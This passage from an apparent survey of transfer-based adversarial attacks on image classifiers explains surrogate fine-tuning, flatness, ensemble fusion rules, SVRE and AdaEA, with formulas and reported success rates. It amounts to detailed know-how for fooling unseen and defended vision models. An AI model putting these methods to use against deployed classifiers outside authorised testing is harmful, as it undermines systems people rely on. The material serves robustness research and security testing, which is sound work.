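Gubri and colleagues found that the collected weights lie in flatter regions than the starting network, where the training loss changes less as the weights move, and that attacks on these networks end at flatter points in pixel space. A calculation with the first layer shows why the two findings might be related. Changing its weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ has the same effect on the rest of the network as changing the image by any $\Delta x$ that satisfies $W \Delta x = \Delta W x$. If the loss changes little under the change in weights, it therefore also changes little under the change in the image.

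Flatness in pixel space should then help because the target's loss surface is a displaced version of the surrogate's. If the displacement is $s$ and the attack has reached a peak of the surrogate's loss with curvature $\kappa$, the loss on the target is roughly

$$L_{\text{target}}(x') \approx L_{\text{surrogate}}(x') - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2$$

Suppose the surrogate's loss is 5 at two peaks, one with a curvature of 2 and the other with a curvature of 50, and the target's peaks are displaced from the surrogate's by 0.4. The target's loss is then 4.84 at the surrogate's flat peak but only 1 at its sharp one. An attacker who looks only at the surrogate's loss has no reason to prefer either peak.

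Gubri and colleagues call this the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis and consider it most plausible for networks of the same or similar architecture. They caution that the flattest possible loss surface has no gradient, which would make the attack impossible. Their results also suggest that flatness is only part of the explanation. Averaging the collected weights into one network produced most of the gain on a ResNet-50 but about half on DenseNet-201. The rest came from using many different networks.

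### The Bayesian attack

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. Bayesian methods treat the weights as uncertain and estimate a probability distribution over them, the posterior, given the training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that if the unseen target is itself a draw from some such distribution, the attacker should fool the distribution as a whole. The attack samples $M$ networks and raises their average loss:

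$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L(x', y; w_j), \qquad w_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat w, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the trained network's weights and $\sigma$ sets how far the samples are from them. Drawing new samples at each step makes the attack behave as if it had infinitely many surrogates, and the attack computes $M$ gradients per step.

Simply adding this noise to a trained network already helps, but large values of $\sigma$ produce samples that classify badly. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore fine-tune $\hat w$ first so that its neighbours also work. Averaging the loss over many samples would be expensive, so they optimise against the worst likely one, which they approximate by a single step up the loss:

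$$\Delta w^* = \lambda\, \frac{\nabla_w L(\hat w)}{\|\nabla_w L(\hat w)\|_2}$$

Minimising the loss at $\hat w + \Delta w^*$ is approximately sharpness-aware minimisation, the training method that improved surrogates in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Each fine-tuning step takes two gradient computations instead of one. The fullest version also replaces the uniform noise with SWAG, which estimates the shape of the distribution from the weights that training passes through, much as LGV does.

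Their CIFAR-10 experiment measured the contribution of each step, using a ResNet-18 surrogate, six targets of other architectures, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and ten repetitions. The plain iterative attack had an average success rate of 43.1%. Sampling around the unchanged weights raised this to 57.4%, fine-tuning to 79.0% and SWAG to 83.4%. Success against the hardest target, a PyramidNet trained with heavy augmentation, rose from 12.7% to 48.9%. Fine-tuning also raised the surrogate's accuracy from 91.7% to 92.7%, and that of the worst of 100 sampled models from 90.6% to 91.9%.

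On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack success rate on Inception-v3 rose from 15.6% to 73.1%, compared with 45.8% for LGV. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) then randomly varied the input as well as the weights.

The obvious weakness is sensitivity to $\sigma$. Without fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 gain was largest at $\sigma = 0.012$, but that value is unlikely to suit another network because weight scales differ between architectures.

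### Fitting the surrogate to the data or to a second network

LGV and the Bayesian attack look for better weights without saying what the surrogate's gradient ought to be. The Distribution Relevant Attack defines an ideal gradient. If $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of the image $x$ among real images of class $y$, then $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$ is the direction that makes $x$ more typical of its class. Every network trained on the same kind of data should have learned something about this direction, so moving against it should fool all of them. The attack fine-tunes the surrogate with the usual classification loss plus the term

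$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)\big\|^2$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the surrogate's probability for the true label. No one knows $p(x \mid y)$, but a standard identity called score matching removes it. With $\ell = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the term equals, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla_x^2 \ell)\,\big]$$

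The first part is an input-gradient penalty, like the one that improved surrogates trained from scratch. The second rewards a loss that rises in every direction around a real image. Its second derivatives make fine-tuning take more compute than ordinary training, but the attack afterwards needs no extra compute.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, tested the method as a baseline, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and an iterative attack. It raised average success on ten targets from 13.4% to 20.5%, but the gains were very uneven. They were largest on MobileNet, from 36.6% to 56.7%, and on three adversarially trained networks, from 5–11% to 17–27%. Success fell slightly on SENet and the transformers Visformer and Swin. This pattern resembles the effect of adversarially training a surrogate, which is plausible given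 the gradient penalty. A tester attacking an ordinary transformer could do worse with the tuned network than with the original.

Model Alignment fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its predicted probabilities closer to those of a second, independently trained network, the witness, which is held fixed. This requires some training images but no labels, since the witness's predictions serve as the targets. If the surrogate relies on patterns that the witness does not use, the fine-tuning should weaken that reliance.

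In the linear example from the discussion of why transfer works, attacking the average of two surrogates lowered the target's score by the full $6\epsilon$, against $4\epsilon$ for either alone. Moving a surrogate's weights halfway to those of a witness has the same effect. Moving them all the way turns the surrogate into the witness, and the result is $4\epsilon$ again. If the witness shares the surrogate's mistakes, alignment doesn't help, however far the weights move. The right amount of alignment therefore depends on the surrogate and the witness, and the attacker has to find it using models other than the target.

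### Adjusting the weights during the attack

Adversarial Weight Tuning adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack using the adversarial examples themselves, so it needs no training set. The adjustments are meant to make the loss surface smoother and its peak flatter. Each one requires a gradient with respect to the weights, which adds computation for every image.

Liu, Guo and Gao use a closely related scheme in their attack, BMAT. Its central objective is a contest between the perturbation and the weights:

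$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{w} \; L(x', y; w) + \tau L(x, y; w)$$

The method updates the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss and the weights to lower it, so the surrogate gets a few steps of adversarial training on the images under attack. The second term keeps it accurate on the clean images. One backward pass supplies both gradients. After each batch of images, the method restores the original weights so that the changes do not build up. BMAT also learns a starting perturbation for the final attack.

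One version of BMAT adjusts the surrogate's weights only while learning the starting point, and another keeps adjusting them during the final attack, so the gain from each part can be measured separately. With a ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, a baseline attack with momentum and random resizing had an average success rate of 39.5% on the ten targets, compared with 46.5% for the first version and 49.3% for the second. The baseline took 0.35 seconds per image, the first version 1.49 and the second 1.62, and peak memory roughly tripled from the baseline. Continuing to adjust the weights helped most against the adversarially trained targets, where it added 4 points.

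More computation alone does not produce such gains. Increasing the steps of a plain iterative attack from 10 to 40 raised its average success only from 13.4% to 13.7%. On image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, adjusting the weights strengthened the attack on transformers but slightly weakened it on convolutional networks similar to the surrogate. Too much adjustment presumably acts like a large adversarial training budget, making the surrogate so robust that the attack can no longer fool it.

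### The objection to flatness

Flatness is not all that matters in a surrogate, and it is also difficult to measure, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*. They study the loss around the adversarial example in pixel space, where earlier attacks had measured flatness by the largest drop in loss within a small neighbourhood or by the largest gradient there. The first measure can miss a steep drop in loss just outside the neighbourhood if the neighbourhood is too small. The second fails where a flat patch lies among steep slopes, which they call deceptive flatness. Their attack uses a combination of both measures, written $\Psi$ below.

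Their theory includes a bound on how the example does on the target. Restated in terms of the ordinary loss, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{target}}\big] \;\ge\; L_{\text{surrogate}}(x') - \Psi(x') - D$$

where the average runs over points near $x'$ and $D$ is the largest difference between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood. Finding a flatter peak reduces $\Psi$ but has no effect on $D$, which depends on the target.

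Their results show how much $D$ can matter. At 16/255, their examples made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 95.2% of the time and the transformer ViT-B/16 56.7%. Those made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-101 99.9% of the time and ViT-B/16 48.7%. In each pair of comparisons, the examples are equally flat on the surrogate, so the difference must come from the targets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the new attack beat the best earlier flatness method on ViT-B/16 by only one point.

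This is indirect evidence about LGV and the Bayesian attack, because it concerns flatness around the example and the comparison includes no method that tunes weights. LGV's results, 95.4% on another ResNet-50 and 25.3% on Inception-v3, also support the conclusion, as does the earlier finding that label smoothing makes a surrogate smoother but its examples less transferable. A tuned surrogate needs gradients that resemble the target's as well as a flat loss surface.

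### Sensitivity to the base network and the budget

Nearly every method here has a hyperparameter whose best value depends on the network. Tuning it against the target would give the attacker information that the strict transfer setting rules out, and would inflate the result. Wu and colleagues tuned on another available model, which is sounder. Gubri and colleagues chose their hyperparameters on a separate set of images. By contrast, Guo and colleagues reported the Skip Gradient Method at its best decay factor, which favored that competing method in their comparison.

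The budget changes how large an improvement appears. Guo and colleagues' averages for Linear Backpropagation on ImageNet, in per cent, illustrate this:

| Budget (0-to-1 scale) | Plain iterative attack | Linear Backpropagation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (about 8/255) | 22.2 | 46.2 | 24.1 |
| 0.05 (about 13/255) | 38.6 | 75.5 | 36.9 |
| 0.1 (about 26/255) | 63.1 | 96.9 | 33.8 |

Tuning doubles the success rate at the smallest budget but adds the fewest percentage points there. At the largest budget, the tuned attack succeeds close to 100% of the time and has little room to improve. The same method can therefore look modest or dramatic depending on the budget reported. Error rates on defended targets rise more slowly with budget. On an adversarially trained ResNet, the error rate went only from 37.1% at the smallest budget to 48.6% at the largest.

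Some results reproduce well. For Linear Backpropagation from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 at about 8/255, Guo and colleagues reported a success rate of 30.8%, Wang, Tong and He 27.2%, and Li, Guo and colleagues 30.0%, though the first and last papers share authors. The Bayesian attack is less consistent. In its original paper it fooled MobileNet 97.5% of the time from a ResNet-50, but in Liu, Guo and Gao's comparison it did so 57.2% of the time, and the average over ten targets rose only from 13.4% to 16.4%. When Liu, Guo and Gao added it to an attack with random resizing, the average fell from about 28% to about 21%. They used Inception-v3 as the ensemble model for this baseline, so their set-up probably differs from the original in important ways. A tester who gets a weak result from the Bayesian attack should check the fine-tuning and the choice of base network before concluding that the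 target is robust.

Tuning also cannot make a convolutional surrogate resemble a transformer. In the same comparison, the plain iterative attack from ResNet-50 fooled ViT 4.2% of the time. The Skip Gradient Method raised this rate to 8.1% and Ghost Networks raised it to 4.6%, while the Bayesian attack lowered it to 3.8%.

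## Fusing the outputs of several surrogates

Tuning a ResNet-50 doesn't change its basic architecture. A tester who has several networks can instead attack them together. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2016 that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another one. A perturbation that works on four different networks probably exploits something they have in common, and a fifth network trained on similar photographs is likely to have the same weakness.

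This argument is about images that fool every surrogate. But an attack maximises a single number computed from all the surrogates, and that number can be large even when one of them still classifies the image correctly. Fusion rules, the ways of computing this number, differ in how evenly they spread the attack over the surrogates.

### The four rules

Suppose there are $K$ surrogates. Surrogate $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the weights sum to 1. It turns the image $x'$ into logits $z_k$ and then into probabilities $p_k = \mathrm{softmax}(z_k)$. Most attacks set every weight to $1/K$, although some adapt them as they run.

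Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_{k,y}$$

Dong and colleagues added two alternatives. Logit averaging combines the raw scores first and computes one set of probabilities from the result, while loss averaging computes each surrogate's loss separately and combines the losses:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\log \Big[\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k\Big)\Big]_y, \qquad L_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log p_{k,y}$$

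The longitudinal rule, which Li and colleagues introduced with Ghost Networks, does not combine outputs at all. It attacks one surrogate per step and moves on to the next:

$$L_t = -\log p_{k(t),\,y}, \qquad k(t) = 1 + (t \bmod K)$$

With any of the four, the attacker replaces $L$ with the fused loss in the iterative or momentum attack and leaves the rest unchanged.

### How much each surrogate counts

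The attack reaches the pixels through each surrogate's logits, so the derivative of the fused loss with respect to those logits shows how hard the attack pushes on each surrogate. For class $c$ of surrogate $k$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{loss}}}{\partial z_{k,c}} = w_k\big(p_{k,c} - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\big)$$

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{prob}}}{\partial z_{k,c}} = w_k\,\frac{p_{k,y}}{\sum_j w_j p_{j,y}}\,\big(p_{k,c} - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\big)$$

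$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_{k,c}} = w_k\big(q_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\big), \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_j w_j z_j\Big)$$

With loss averaging, the gradient with respect to a surrogate's logits depends only on that surrogate's probabilities. Probability averaging multiplies this gradient by the ratio of the surrogate's confidence in the true label to the average confidence, which reduces it for surrogates that already misclassify the image. With logit averaging, all equally weighted surrogates receive the same gradient, because the probabilities $q$ are computed from the combined logits.

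An example with two classes and two equally weighted models shows the difference. Let the margin $m_k$ be model $k$'s logit for the true class minus its logit for the wrong one, so that $p_{k,y} = 1/(1+e^{-m_k})$. Model A has a margin of −2, so it already mislabels the image and gives the true class a probability of 0.119. Model B labels the image correctly, with a margin of +4 and a true-class probability of 0.982. The push on a model is the rate at which the fused loss rises as that model's margin falls.

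With loss averaging, the pushes are

$$\tfrac12(1-0.119) = 0.440 \ \text{ on A}, \qquad \tfrac12(1-0.982) = 0.009 \ \text{ on B}$$

With probability averaging, the average probability of the true class is 0.551, and the pushes are

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 0.119 \cdot 0.881}{0.551} = 0.095 \ \text{ on A}, \qquad \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 0.982 \cdot 0.018}{0.551} = 0.016 \ \text{ on B}$$

With logit averaging, the combined margin is $(-2+4)/2 = 1$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.731, and each model receives $\tfrac12(1-0.731) = 0.134$.

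| Rule | Push on A (already wrong) | Push on B (still right) | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaging | 0.440 | 0.009 | 2% |
| Probability averaging | 0.095 | 0.016 | 14% |
| Logit averaging | 0.134 | 0.134 | 50% |
| Longitudinal | 0.881 on A's turn | 0.018 on B's turn | half of the steps |

Only each model's share of the gradient matters here, because the sign step discards the gradient's overall size. The small total under probability averaging therefore does not weaken the attack. For the same reason, the longitudinal rule treats the two models evenly. On B's turn the gradient is tiny, but its sign moves the pixels as far as A's does. The momentum attack normalises each step's gradient, so B's direction also gets full weight in the running total.

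### What this means for a held-out target

Under loss averaging, 98% of the push falls on A, which already gives the wrong answer. Further steps lower A's margin, but they help against B only if the two models' pixel gradients agree. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, so this help is often small. The attack becomes roughly a single-surrogate attack on A and overfits to A, as described earlier. A target that resembles B will probably still classify the image correctly.

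Logit averaging avoids this imbalance but has other weaknesses. It weights the models' logits equally, but models whose logits change faster as the image changes have more influence on the pixels. Multiplying all of A's logits by three would leave its labels the same but triple its contribution to the pixel gradient. An attack can also lower the combined margin by causing a large error in one model while leaving another unaffected. If A's margin is −10 and B's is still +4, the combined margin is −3 and the ensemble is wrong, even though B is as confident as before.

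When there are many classes, loss averaging also pushes each surrogate towards the wrong classes to which it already assigns the highest probabilities, whereas logit averaging pushes all the surrogates towards the same wrong classes. A perturbation with a shared target seems more likely to transfer to a new network, though the experiments below do not isolate this effect.

The balance changes in a targeted attack, where the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class $y^*$. Suppose one of two surrogates gives that class a probability of 0.98 and the other gives it 0.001. Loss averaging puts 98% of the push on the second network, which the attack has not yet fooled. Probability averaging puts only 5% there, because the second network's tiny probability scales its push down. A ranking of the rules from untargeted tests therefore may not hold for targeted ones.

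### The first ensemble experiments

Liu and colleagues made adversarial images against four of their five networks together, weighting them equally, and tested the images on the fifth. The held-out network classified at most 6% of the untargeted images correctly. When the images were made on a single network, other networks classified 5% to 39% of them correctly, even though the perturbations were larger (about 23 levels per pixel value on average, against 17).

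The targeted results were weaker and varied even among the surrogates. When VGG-16 was among the four, it gave the chosen label to 97% to 99% of the images, while the other members did so for between 69% and 90%. Liu and colleagues pointed out that nothing in the objective forces every network to output the chosen label. The derivative of probability averaging supports this, because one network that gives the chosen label a high probability is enough to lower the loss. This may not be the whole explanation. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients, and they computed its update separately for each network before adding the four together, which should have evened out the networks' influence.

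Among held-out networks, the three ResNets gave the attacker's chosen label for 38% to 46% of the images, VGG-16 for 24% and GoogLeNet for 11%. The ensemble used against each ResNet contained the other two, so the higher figures partly reflect their similar architectures. On Clarifai's service, fusion raised the share of targeted images given an irrelevant label from 57% to 76%.

One-step attacks gained much less from fusion. Liu and colleagues found that targeted one-step images made on four networks transferred no better than those made on one, and that untargeted ones did not fool all the networks they were made on. They suggested that one reason was the networks' nearly perpendicular gradients. The average of four perpendicular gradients of equal length has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so a single step along it is half as effective against any one network as a step along that network's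 own gradient. An iterative attack can make up for this in later steps.

Dong and colleagues ran the first comparison of the three averaging rules. They attacked three of the networks Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 at a budget of 16/255 and tested on the fourth, holding out each network in turn. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the four held-out networks.

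| Rule | Held out, one-step | Held out, iterative | Held out, momentum | Attacked ensemble, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit averaging | 40.1 | 57.8 | 78.8 | 99.7 |
| Probability averaging | 37.4 | 50.8 | 75.4 | 96.9 |
| Loss averaging | 36.9 | 49.8 | 72.6 | 95.5 |

Logit averaging had the highest held-out rate in all 12 comparisons, and probability averaging beat loss averaging in 11 of them. Loss averaging also did worst on the ensemble itself, as one would expect if it gives too little weight to surrogates that still classify the image correctly with high confidence. The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of rule, since adding momentum raised the held-out rate by more than 20 points under every rule. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks of a 2017 NIPS competition with entries that used logit averaging.

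### Later rankings

Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, compared all four rules. Their surrogates were ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet, and the targets were VGG-19, ResNeXt-50 and the transformers ViT and Swin. With the momentum attack, 10 iterations and a budget of 16/255, the average success rate was 85.2% for the longitudinal rule, 82.3% for logit averaging, 73.5% for probability averaging and 72.4% for loss averaging. Randomly shuffling the order of the surrogates raised the longitudinal rule's average to 87.8%.

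The three averaging rules rank in the same order as in Dong and colleagues' test, even though the surrogates differ and the targets include two transformers. Logit averaging's advantage over the other two is therefore fairly secure for untargeted attacks. The longitudinal rule's lead is less secure, because 2.9 points is a small margin for a test with one set of surrogates. With a differently transformed copy of the image for each surrogate, logit averaging reached 86.5%, higher than the longitudinal rule without shuffling.

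Zhang, Yao and Wang explain the ranking by gradient strength, arguing that logit averaging produces a much stronger gradient than loss averaging. This is doubtful because the sign step discards the gradient's strength, and in the two-model example loss averaging has the larger total push (0.449 against 0.269). Their formula for logit averaging also uses the mean of the surrogates' probabilities where the correct derivative has the softmax of their averaged logits. The formula still gives every surrogate the same push, which is probably the better explanation of the ranking.

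Two other results go against the longitudinal rule. In one, Li and colleagues compared attacking ten ghosts of one network in turn with attacking ten together at every step. Across six base networks and two attacks, attacking them together had a higher success rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, the same rate in one and a lower rate in one. The ghosts all come from one trained network and should have similar margins on most images, so averaging them neglects none of them and leaves little imbalance for the longitudinal rule to correct.

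The other result is in an appendix of *Bag of Tricks* itself, which compares an attack that uses a random subset of the surrogates in each iteration with one that uses all of them. With the same additional improvements applied to both, using all the surrogates was at least as successful on each of seven defended or transformer targets, with a lead of up to 3.5 points. The researchers concluded that attacks transfer better when they use every model in each iteration, which is hard to reconcile with ranking the longitudinal rule first.

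Logit averaging is still the common default. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) adopts it for its simplicity and effectiveness, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues used it with equal weights to test their flatness attack on pairs of networks. Neither paper is a new test of the fusion rules.

### Cost in gradient evaluations

An attack with $T$ steps on $K$ surrogates needs $K \times T$ gradient evaluations under each of the three averaging rules and $T$ under the longitudinal rule. With four surrogates and ten steps, that is 40 evaluations versus 10. However, the longitudinal rule then uses two of the surrogates three times and the other two only twice. If there are more surrogates than steps, it never uses some of them.

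The averaging rules also differ in how much memory they need. With loss averaging, the tester can process the surrogates one at a time and add up their gradients. With probability averaging, the tester can also process them one at a time, adding up the gradients of the weighted probabilities and then dividing the sum by the average probability. Logit averaging needs the outputs of all the surrogates before the backward pass can begin, so the tester must either keep every network's intermediate values in memory or run each network forward twice. The longitudinal rule needs only one network at a time.

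These differences make comparisons at a fixed number of steps hard to interpret. In Li and colleagues' test, attacking ten ghosts together did only modestly better than attacking them in turn and took ten times as much computation. *Bag of Tricks* sets 10 iterations for the ensemble attacks but also describes its approach as using all the models in each iteration, so the amount of computation is unclear. If a longitudinal iteration went through all four surrogates, it took as much computation as averaging them but made four times as many steps. A fair test would give every rule the same number of gradient evaluations.

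Extra steps are a poor use of spare computation when an attack simply averages the surrogates. In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran a momentum attack on four averaged networks and increased the number of steps to 90 (360 gradient evaluations). Success on unseen models gradually fell as the attack overfit to the ensemble, much as the plain iterative attack overfits to a single surrogate.

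The two kinds of fusion also work well together. Li and colleagues averaged five different networks, replacing each with a new ghost at every step. With momentum and a budget of 8/255, this raised the average success rate on the sixth network from 73.1% to 82.2%. With all six ordinary networks as surrogates, the average success rate on three adversarially trained networks rose from 24.3% to 31.2%.

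### How failure shows

A failed fusion attack typically has a success rate near 100% on every surrogate and a low rate on a network outside the ensemble. The table gives four cases, in per cent, all from momentum attacks. The first three use a budget of 16/255, and the last uses budgets between 4/255 and 16/255.

| Test | Surrogates | On the surrogates | On models outside the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
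| Dong and colleagues | Six networks, including two adversarially trained | 99.3–99.7 | 23.3–40.3 on a third adversarially trained network |
| Xiong and colleagues | Four ordinary networks | 99.5–99.9 | 32.3–50.5 on three adversarially trained networks |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 | 99.4–100 | 32.2–67.5 on four networks with transformer components |
| Li and colleagues' rerun of the 2017 winning entry | Eight networks | 93.0–97.3 on three of them | 13.6–43.9 on three defences |

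In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, fusion raised the success rate against the transformer ViT from 14.5% with ResNet-50 alone to 32.2%. But all four surrogates are convolutional, so what they share is partly specific to convolutional networks. Against the adversarially trained target, fusion raised the rate only from 40.6% to 43.4%, and the target would probably make most of these errors without an attack. The rates were also low against two other defences, at 31.4% for randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of the image, and 20.6% for DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations before classification.

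The fused loss alone cannot reveal this kind of failure, and the average success rate over the surrogates can hide another. If one surrogate stays at 60% while the others reach 100%, the fusion rule is giving it too little weight or its logits are too small to matter. The tester should therefore record each surrogate's success rate separately. The tester can also estimate transfer without using the target by leaving out each surrogate in turn, attacking the rest and testing on the one left out, as Liu et al. and Dong et al. did. This estimate is too optimistic if the omitted network has a close relative in the ensemble.

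A low success rate may come from a weak attack rather than a robust target, as with a single surrogate. Xiong and colleagues attacked the same four ordinary networks in several ways, averaging their logits each time. The plain iterative attack fooled the three adversarially trained networks 22.4% of the time on average, and the momentum attack 44.0%. Adding three input transformations (random resizing, shifting, and rescaling of pixel values) raised the rate to 94.4%. All three attacks fooled the surrogates at least 99% of the time.

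## Reducing conflict between surrogates and weighting them

The gradients of different ImageNet networks are nearly perpendicular, so much of each cancels when an attack averages several surrogates. This is called gradient conflict, and several later attacks try to reduce it or change the weight given to each surrogate.

### What averaging does to the gradient

Suppose $K$ surrogates have gradients of length 1, and any two of these gradients have the cosine $c$. Their average has the length

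$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\,c}{K}}$$

For perpendicular gradients this is $1/\sqrt{K}$, which falls from 0.5 for four surrogates to 0.18 for 30. It is also the cosine between the average gradient and each surrogate's gradient.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this shrinkage on ImageNet classifiers in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They ran 10 steps of the momentum attack on ensembles of 1 to 30 networks and measured the size of the averaged gradient at the resulting images. The averaged gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew, but the gradient found by the Common Weakness Attack, described below, did not. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary networks have little meaning and point in random directions.

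A short average gradient isn't necessarily a bad attack direction. The momentum attack divides each gradient by its size, and much of what cancels is specific to one network and would not have transferred anyway. If the target's gradient also has cosine $c$ with every surrogate's, its cosine with the average is $c$ divided by the length above. With $c = 0.1$, that cosine rises from 0.10 for one surrogate to 0.18 for four and 0.28 for 30, while the length falls from 1 to 0.57 and then 0.36. The gradient also vanishes when the attack reaches a peak of the fused loss, so a short gradient can have a cause other than conflict. In the scaling-law study, the momentum attack's success kept rising as the ensemble grew, although it did worse than attacks that reduce conflict.

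Conflict does more harm when the surrogates are unequal. Suppose three convolutional networks have gradients with a cosine of 0.4 with one another, and a transformer has a gradient perpendicular to all three. The average gradient has a cosine of 0.71 with each convolutional network's gradient and 0.40 with the transformer's. If the transformer's gradient is only a third as long as the others, its cosine with the average drops to 0.14. The transformer then has almost no influence on the attack, so the resulting perturbation will probably not fool another transformer.

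*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) divides the work that followed plain averaging into attacks that reduce the discrepancies among surrogates and attacks that adjust their weights.

### SVRE

Xiong and colleagues treat the surrogates like a batch of training examples and borrow a method for reducing the variance of gradients in training. Their attack, SVRE, carries out each step as follows:

1. Compute the fused gradient $\bar g$ of all the surrogates at the current image $x_t$.
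2. Copy $x_t$ to a trial image $\tilde x_0$, then repeat $M$ times: pick a surrogate $k$ at random, compute the corrected gradient below, add it to a running total, and move the trial image along the sign of that total.
3. Discard the trial image, add the running total to the attack's momentum and take one real step from $x_t$.

$$\tilde g_m = \nabla L_k(\tilde x_m) - \big(\nabla L_k(x_t) - \bar g\big)$$

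The bracket is the difference between surrogate $k$'s gradient and the ensemble's gradient at $x_t$. For example, suppose the gradients of two surrogates at $x_t$ are $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, so that $\bar g = (1, 1)$. At the trial image, the first surrogate's gradient has changed to $(2.5, -0.5)$. Without correction, this gradient would lower the second pixel. The corrected gradient is $(2.5, -0.5) - (2, -2) = (0.5, 1.5)$, which raises both pixels. The correction removes the surrogate's difference from the ensemble at $x_t$ but keeps the change in its gradient between $x_t$ and the trial image. Over many random picks, the corrected gradients average out to the ensemble's gradient at the trial image, exactly with loss averaging and approximately with logit averaging.

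Xiong and colleagues ran 10-step attacks on three of four ordinary ImageNet networks at a budget of 16/255 and tested them on the fourth. Compared with logit averaging, SVRE raised average success from 62.8% to 79.0% for the plain iterative attack and from 84.1% to 93.6% for the momentum attack. With three input transformations added, success rose only from 97.1% to 98.4%, partly because it was already close to 100%. Against the three adversarially trained networks, SVRE raised the momentum attack's success from 44.0% to 54.2%.

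Each step takes $K + 2M$ gradient evaluations instead of $K$. With four surrogates and the recommended $M = 16$, that is 36 instead of 4, or nine times the computation. Giving the averaged attack the same number of evaluations lowered its success, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

SVRE is sensitive to the number of inner steps, $M$, and to their size. Success peaked at about $M = 16$ and fell on either side, and the best step size differed between base attacks. Poor settings may even weaken the base attack. In a CIFAR-10 rerun reported in the paper on AdaEA, the next method, SVRE lowered the momentum attack's average success from 37.1% to 23.0%, and from 72.4% to 33.5% when random resizing was added. The rerun used four inner steps, described there as the default, but Xiong and colleagues set $M$ to four times the number of surrogates, which would have been 16. This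 difference may explain at least part of the drop.

### AdaEA

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, weight each surrogate by how well its gradient transfers to the others. Their attack, AdaEA, runs a small transfer test at every step. For each surrogate $i$, it takes a trial step along the sign of that surrogate's gradient and records the loss $s_{k,i}$ of every surrogate $k$ on the trial image. The weight of surrogate $i$ is then

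$$w_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

Each ratio compares the damage that surrogate $i$'s gradient does to surrogate $k$ with the damage from $k$'s own gradient. If two surrogates have ratios of 0.6 and 0.4, the recommended $\beta = 10$ gives them weights of 88% and 12%. With $\beta = 1$ the weights would be 55% and 45%, and with $\beta = 20$ they would be 98% and 2%, which is almost an attack on a single network.

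AdaEA also filters out pixels on which the surrogates disagree. At each pixel, a surrogate's gradient is a vector of three numbers, one per colour channel. AdaEA averages the cosine between these vectors over all pairs of surrogates and sets the fused gradient to zero wherever the average is at or below a threshold $\eta = -0.3$.

The surrogates in the main experiment were ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and two small transformers, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny. The targets were four convolutional networks and four transformers. The attack took 20 plain iterative steps at 8/255. AdaEA raised average success from 26.6% to 45.1% on CIFAR-10, but only from 46.4% to 49.4% on ImageNet. Nearly all of the ImageNet gain came from the transformer targets; success against ResNet-50, for example, only went from 52.9% to 53.1%. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, the weights alone raised average success from 27.3% to 39.8%,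 the filter alone raised it to 42.4%, and the two together raised it to 44.8%, so their gains largely overlap.

With four surrogates, the trial images require 16 extra forward passes per step, and the attack must hold all the surrogates' gradients in memory. The settings are a bigger problem than the computation. Raising $\beta$ improved transfer to transformers but worsened transfer to convolutional networks, and a value of 10 was the best compromise.

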